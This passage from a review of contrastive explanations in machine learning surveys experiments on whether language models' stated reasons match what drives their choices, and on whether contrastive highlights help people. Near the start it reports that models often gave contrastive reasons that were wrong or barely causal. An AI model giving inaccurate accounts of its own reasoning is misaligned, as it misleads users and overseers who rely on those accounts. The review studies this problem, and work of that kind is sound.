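Each question came with short profiles of four or six candidates, such as films. The model chose one, then identified a candidate it had ruled out and what that profile lacked. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected "The Hole in the Wall" because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence from another film's profile about a director who died in 2010 and asked the question again in a new conversation. The model then chose "The Hole in the Wall". Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place did not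 change its original answer, and neither did adding either sentence to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned.

The table compares pairs of edits. The first number before each bracket is the number of questions in which only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, and the second is the number in which only the second edit did. The p-values in brackets are corrected for the study's 12 comparisons.

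| Edits compared | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both added to the rejected rival | 25 and 7 (0.02) | 10 and 6 (1.00) | 32 and 15 (0.15) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both added to an unmentioned candidate | 17 and 6 (0.24) | 13 and 4 (0.25) | 22 and 5 (0.02) |
| Missing fact added to the rival or to an unmentioned candidate | 34 and 18 (0.24) | 15 and 18 (1.00) | 51 and 25 (0.03) |
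| Irrelevant sentence added to the rival or to an unmentioned candidate | 19 and 9 (0.35) | 11 and 9 (1.00) | 36 and 9 (0.0008) |

The three columns have about 380, 310 and 550 questions. In the first column, the missing fact therefore moved the choice to the rejected rival in only about 5% more questions than an irrelevant sentence did. This result held when Rastogi left out any one model. It was weaker and not significant in the third of cases where the two sentences were most similar in fluency.

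The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence. With six options, this changed the choice more often when the sentence was added to the rejected rival than when it was added to an unmentioned candidate. This may be because the rival was already closer to being chosen, with about twice the unmentioned candidate's starting probability, but Rastogi had too little data to confirm this. Differences in starting probability could also affect any other study that compares foils by how often an edit changes the decision.

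The measurements were also fragile. An early version of the program that read the answers mistook a rejected candidate for the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. That error would have made six comparisons significant instead of four. The model's probabilities moved in the opposite direction from its written choices in four of the six comparisons between locations.

A small effect does not prove that the stated reasons were false. The model may have rejected a candidate for several reasons, and supplying one missing fact would not remove the others. Rastogi acknowledges that a switch does not prove that the missing fact caused the original rejection either.

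In about 32% of rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact, so the stated reason was wrong. In a pilot, models gave a contrastive reason in 20.8% of cases without being asked and in 72.5% when asked, while their accuracy stayed at about 68%. Models will usually give a contrastive reason when asked, whether or not that reason played a part in their choice.

Contrastive attributions can also be unfaithful, but they are computed from the model's response to the input, and researchers can check them by changing that input. The 2021 method requires the analyst to list possible reasons in advance, and a model's stated reasons may still be useful as candidates to remove from the input while measuring the effect.

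## Studies with people

Jacovi and colleagues describe contrastive explanations as "inherently intuitive to humans to both produce and comprehend". Researchers can separately test several parts of this claim, including whether people use contrasts when they explain a decision themselves, whether a model's contrastive highlights match the words people would choose, and whether the highlights help a reader predict the model or make better decisions. The highlights could help even if they don't match those words.

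### Do people explain contrastively?

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, noted that nobody had tested whether people's own explanations look more like contrastive ones. They took 100 BIOS biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians, and paid crowdworkers to mark the words that explained each label. One setting asked why the text describes the person as, say, a surgeon, and the other asked why it describes the person as a surgeon rather than a dentist. Three people marked each biography in each setting, and a word counted if most of them chose it.

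People marked an average of four words when they had a foil and eight when they didn't. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" only when they had no foil.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree on every word. Kappa between the two settings ranged from 0.40 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists, about the same as between people in the same setting. Physicians' biographies contain fewer words that indicate the profession. Only half of these biographies contain "medical" or "medicine", whereas every dentist's biography contains a word like "dental", which people always marked. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

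These agreement figures are compatible with a large effect of the foil. Suppose one person marks eight words in a 60-word biography and another marks exactly four of those eight. Kappa is then 0.63, although the second person has left out half of the evidence. The results are therefore consistent with people responding to a foil by leaving out shared evidence, not by looking for different evidence, roughly as the theory of contrastive explanation predicts.

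The instructions make it hard to say how much of this people would do unprompted. Eberle and colleagues told the group with a foil to leave out words that fitted the foil, and the other group to mark all the evidence. They also told both groups that everyone described had one of five medical occupations, and asked the group without a foil to avoid generic words, so that group could already have been contrasting each label with the other four. Eberle and colleagues also caution that people who mark evidence for a label they have been given may not be showing how they would have reached that label themselves.

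In a small pilot study that came closer to spontaneous explanation, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, asked ten people to answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their answers, without telling them what form the explanations should take. One question was about someone with a bag of peanuts and raisins who wants a sweeter snack. A typical contrastive explanation is that peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet. People explicitly contrasted the two options in 76% of the examples from one dataset and 64% of those from another.

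However, each of these questions shows two answers, and the right one often depends on a difference between them. The pilot shows that people readily contrast when they can see an alternative, but not that they do so when they see only a biography and its label.

### Do contrastive highlights match human ones?

Eberle and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 language models to predict the five occupations. They computed an ordinary explanation of the fact's logit and a contrastive explanation of the logit margin, mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation. They then compared both explanations with the words people had marked.

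With all classes combined, the contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed about equally well with both sets of human highlights, differing in kappa by at most 0.06. For physicians, the ordinary explanations agreed somewhat better.

One reason is that the two kinds of model explanation are often nearly the same. On two-class sentiment tasks, the agreement between them was 0.99, as one would expect when evidence for one class is evidence against the only other. With more classes, the similarity depended on the model. The table gives the rank correlation between the two explanations for three sizes of each model, on the biographies and on a task with eight classes of animals:

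| Model | Biographies: small | base | large | Animals: small | base | large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

T5's correlations may be low because it generates the label as text, whereas the researchers gave RoBERTa and GPT-2 a new last layer with one set of weights per class. T5's logit for a label belongs to one token in a large vocabulary and can include evidence common to all five labels, such as signs that the next word should be an occupation. This evidence cancels in the margin. Eberle and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but they suggest that contrast is particularly useful for generative models.

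The two explanations were also more alike when the model was more certain of its label, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.73 for RoBERTa. The averages in the table may therefore understate how much the explanations differ in close decisions, where a user is most likely to ask about an alternative.

To compare the model with people, the researchers kept as many of the model's highest-scoring words as people had marked in the biography. If people marked four words, they kept the model's top four. Both kinds of model explanation therefore had the same length, so a contrastive explanation could not gain from concentrating its scores on fewer words. This may have mattered mostly for T5, since the scores of the other models were about equally concentrated in both settings.

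The number of classes also limits the result. A psychologist and a dentist have little in common, so using one as the foil may remove little from an ordinary explanation of the other. Eberle and colleagues say that datasets with hundreds of closely related labels could give different results.

Even a clear difference in agreement with people would have been evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. People marked no gendered words in these biographies, but such words appeared among the models' five highest-scoring words, especially for nurses and surgeons. These words were most common for GPT-2, which the researchers suggest may partly explain its lower agreement with people.

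### Predicting a language model's choice

Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning read the beginning of a sentence and chose which of two words GPT-2 was more likely to produce next. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words. Half came from the grammar benchmark the researchers had used to test the explanations, and half were words that GPT-2 tends to confuse, such as "wine" and "grape".

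Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 answers. For each pair, the student saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of coloured highlights. GPT-2 had chosen the correct word in half the sentences, so students could not succeed just by picking the word they thought was right.

| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Judged useful |
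|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

Contrast improved accuracy slightly with both methods. The percentages fit 800 answers per row, so students gave 13 more correct answers with contrastive gradient × input than with the ordinary version, and 12 more with contrastive erasure. In a statistical model that allows for differences between students and word pairs, the gain is 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050). This is weak evidence, particularly because there were only ten students and they all knew the field.

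It is also unclear where the gain came from. In the table, contrast helped when GPT-2 was wrong and made little difference or did slight harm when it was right. The statistical model in the appendix shows the opposite pattern, with a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and a non-significant loss of 1.0 point when it was wrong.

The students judged contrastive erasure useful in 64.88% of cases and ordinary erasure useful in 46.50%, but their accuracy was only 1.5 points higher with contrastive erasure. Asking people whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well they can use it.

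Students found some choices hard to predict whichever highlights they saw. They made most of their errors on sentences in which no word favoured either option. The pairs with the lowest accuracy included "son" and "brother", which often fit the same sentence.

The students also saw each explanation together with the choice it explained. Yin and Neubig argue that highlights don't easily give the answer away, and they wanted to know whether an explanation helps with an individual example. The results don't show whether the students learned enough about GPT-2 to predict its behaviour on new sentences without highlights.

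Contrastive explanations might help people with tasks other than prediction. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies software agents that plan from explicit beliefs and goals, cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars. People who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people who received answers to plain "why" questions, but they did not understand the car's behaviour significantly better.

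### Contrasts written in words

Paranjape and colleagues used their pilot study to design explanations in full sentences. They collected patterns that people often used, such as "P are ___ while Q are ___", and had one language model fill in the blanks. A second model then chose an answer using the question and the completed sentences.

Crowdworkers saw the question, the correct answer and an explanation, and judged whether the explanation added helpful evidence. On one dataset they found 42.8% of the contrastive explanations helpful, compared with 22.5% of explanations from an earlier system that generates its own clarifying questions. On the other dataset the figures were 32.8% and 27.7%. The crowdworkers judged fewer than half of the contrastive explanations to be factually correct.

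The sample favoured the contrastive system because the researchers used questions that their model had answered correctly and that a model without explanations had got wrong. The two conditions also differed in more than the contrast, since a completed comparison and a clarifying question involve different kinds of information. A better-controlled test would give people the same fact about the chosen answer, with and without the corresponding fact about the alternative.

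Paranjape and colleagues then swapped the two options in each explanation. The peanuts sentence, for example, would become "raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet". People thought the reversed explanation made the other answer more likely in 66.9% of cases on one dataset and 59.4% on the other. The model's accuracy fell by only about three to five percentage points when it received the reversed explanations. The model still had the original question as input, but it evidently depended on the contrast much less than a reader might assume.

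### Learning from the difference

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which measured whether people got better at choosing exercises for fictional characters. Its analysis included 628 people, who answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without help from a simulated AI system, and then another five alone.

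One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation covers the intensity of the exercise, its benefits and Natalie's preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation starts with the claim that many people would choose resistance training, and then covers only why pilates is better for flexibility.

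To find these differences, the system scored each exercise as a weighted sum of terms for how well it suited the character, then subtracted the foil's terms from the fact's. The result is a list of contributions to a margin, like the products u_i·h_i in the dentist example. GPT-4 turned the list into prose. Three groups saw contrastive explanations, each with a different kind of foil. For one group, the foil was a likely wrong answer, predicted by a separate formula fitted to the choices of people without help. For another, it was a random exercise, and for the third, the participant's own answer.

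| Help during the 14 questions | Later score without help | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer as foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |

People who had seen the predicted foil later scored 0.08 higher than those who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), a difference of less than half a question out of five. While people had help, their accuracy was about the same with either explanation (0.56 and 0.58).

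The random foil helps separate the effect of contrast from that of choosing a good foil. A contrast with a random exercise raised the later score by only 0.02 over the one-sided explanation, and predicting the foil added another 0.06. The second difference was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.09), but it suggests that much of the benefit may have come from warning people about a likely mistake. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a reasonable choice for the character, which may have made the difference between random and predicted foils smaller than it would be in other tasks.

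Contrastive explanations did not make people more careful about wrong recommendations. When the system was wrong, people with help answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. The study's design may have contributed, because whenever the recommendation was wrong, the foil was an even worse exercise, so comparing the two could not lead to the right answer.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people understood the system. The researchers chose the system's errors in advance, and its explanations used an expert's weights even when the recommendation came from the formula for typical human choices. In those cases, the stated reasons could not have been the reasons for the recommendation. The study also covered only one task, tested people immediately afterwards and used crowdworkers rather than professionals.

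### Guessing the reader's foil

The results for predicted and random foils raise the problem of how a system could determine which alternative a reader has in mind. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "because that's where the money is". He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

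*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment with 200 people. Participants read 15 short stories, each with three possible foils. One group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged what might happen next, what was most similar to the event, or what could have happened instead.

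The last of these judgements predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. Learning the outcome changes which alternative seems relevant. In one version of Sally's story, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. A reader might expect Frank to act before the event, but after learning that Sally opened the window, the reader is more likely to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

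Four language models took the same test. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in ten, Mistral-7B's in six and Qwen2.5-7B's in five. Random choice would match in about five. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead also did not reliably predict the foils they chose. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. Their stories describe human actions and offer only three foils each, so the results may not apply directly to questions about a classifier.

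Still, they are a reason not to always use the model's second most probable class as the foil. Comparing against that class helps show how the decision could have changed, but the user may have expected a different class. If a user thought that Dr. Ismaili was a professor, explaining why the model predicted "dentist" rather than "surgeon" will not answer their question.

Asking the user avoids this guess. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, however, participants who gave their own answer first and then saw it compared with the recommendation felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the system than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding. Users who already have a question may not mind naming the alternative, and a classifier with 27 professions could let them choose from a list.

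### Why the results need not conflict

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions even if it differs from the one they would have written. If a classifier relies on pronouns that people consider irrelevant, highlighting those pronouns reduces agreement with people, but they learn something new about the classifier. Contrastive explanations could therefore still help people predict a model's decisions, even though they showed no advantage in the comparison by Eberle and colleagues.

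The studies also differ in how much a foil could change the explanation. For RoBERTa on the biographies, readers of contrastive and ordinary explanations would often have seen almost the same highlights, so neither kind could have helped them much more than the other. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and an ordinary explanation of its choice has to cover grammar, topic and everything else that made the token probable. Yin and Neubig asked students about one pair of words at a time, so most of that information was of no use.

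The people in these studies also had different needs. The crowdworkers who marked biographies already had the correct label and no mistaken belief to fix. The people choosing exercises often held a mistaken belief, which the predicted foil was an attempt to identify.

None of these experiments tested the projection method itself. Jacovi and colleagues used planted cues and case studies in their paper but ran no user study, and Eberle and colleagues remark that the paper did not evaluate "the quality of the explanations per se". No later user study of the method seems to have appeared. Such gaps are common. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers rely heavily on automatic evaluation and that existing user studies give mixed evidence on whether explanations help.

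The closest substitute for a direct test is Yin and Neubig's study of contrastive erasure, a method that also removes words and measures how the balance between two outcomes changes. But they used it to explain a language model's next word rather than a classifier's label. A direct test could show people biographies with either contrastive or ordinary highlights, computed from the same masked texts, and ask which of two professions the classifier had chosen. Testing them again on new biographies without highlights would show whether they had learned anything about the classifier.
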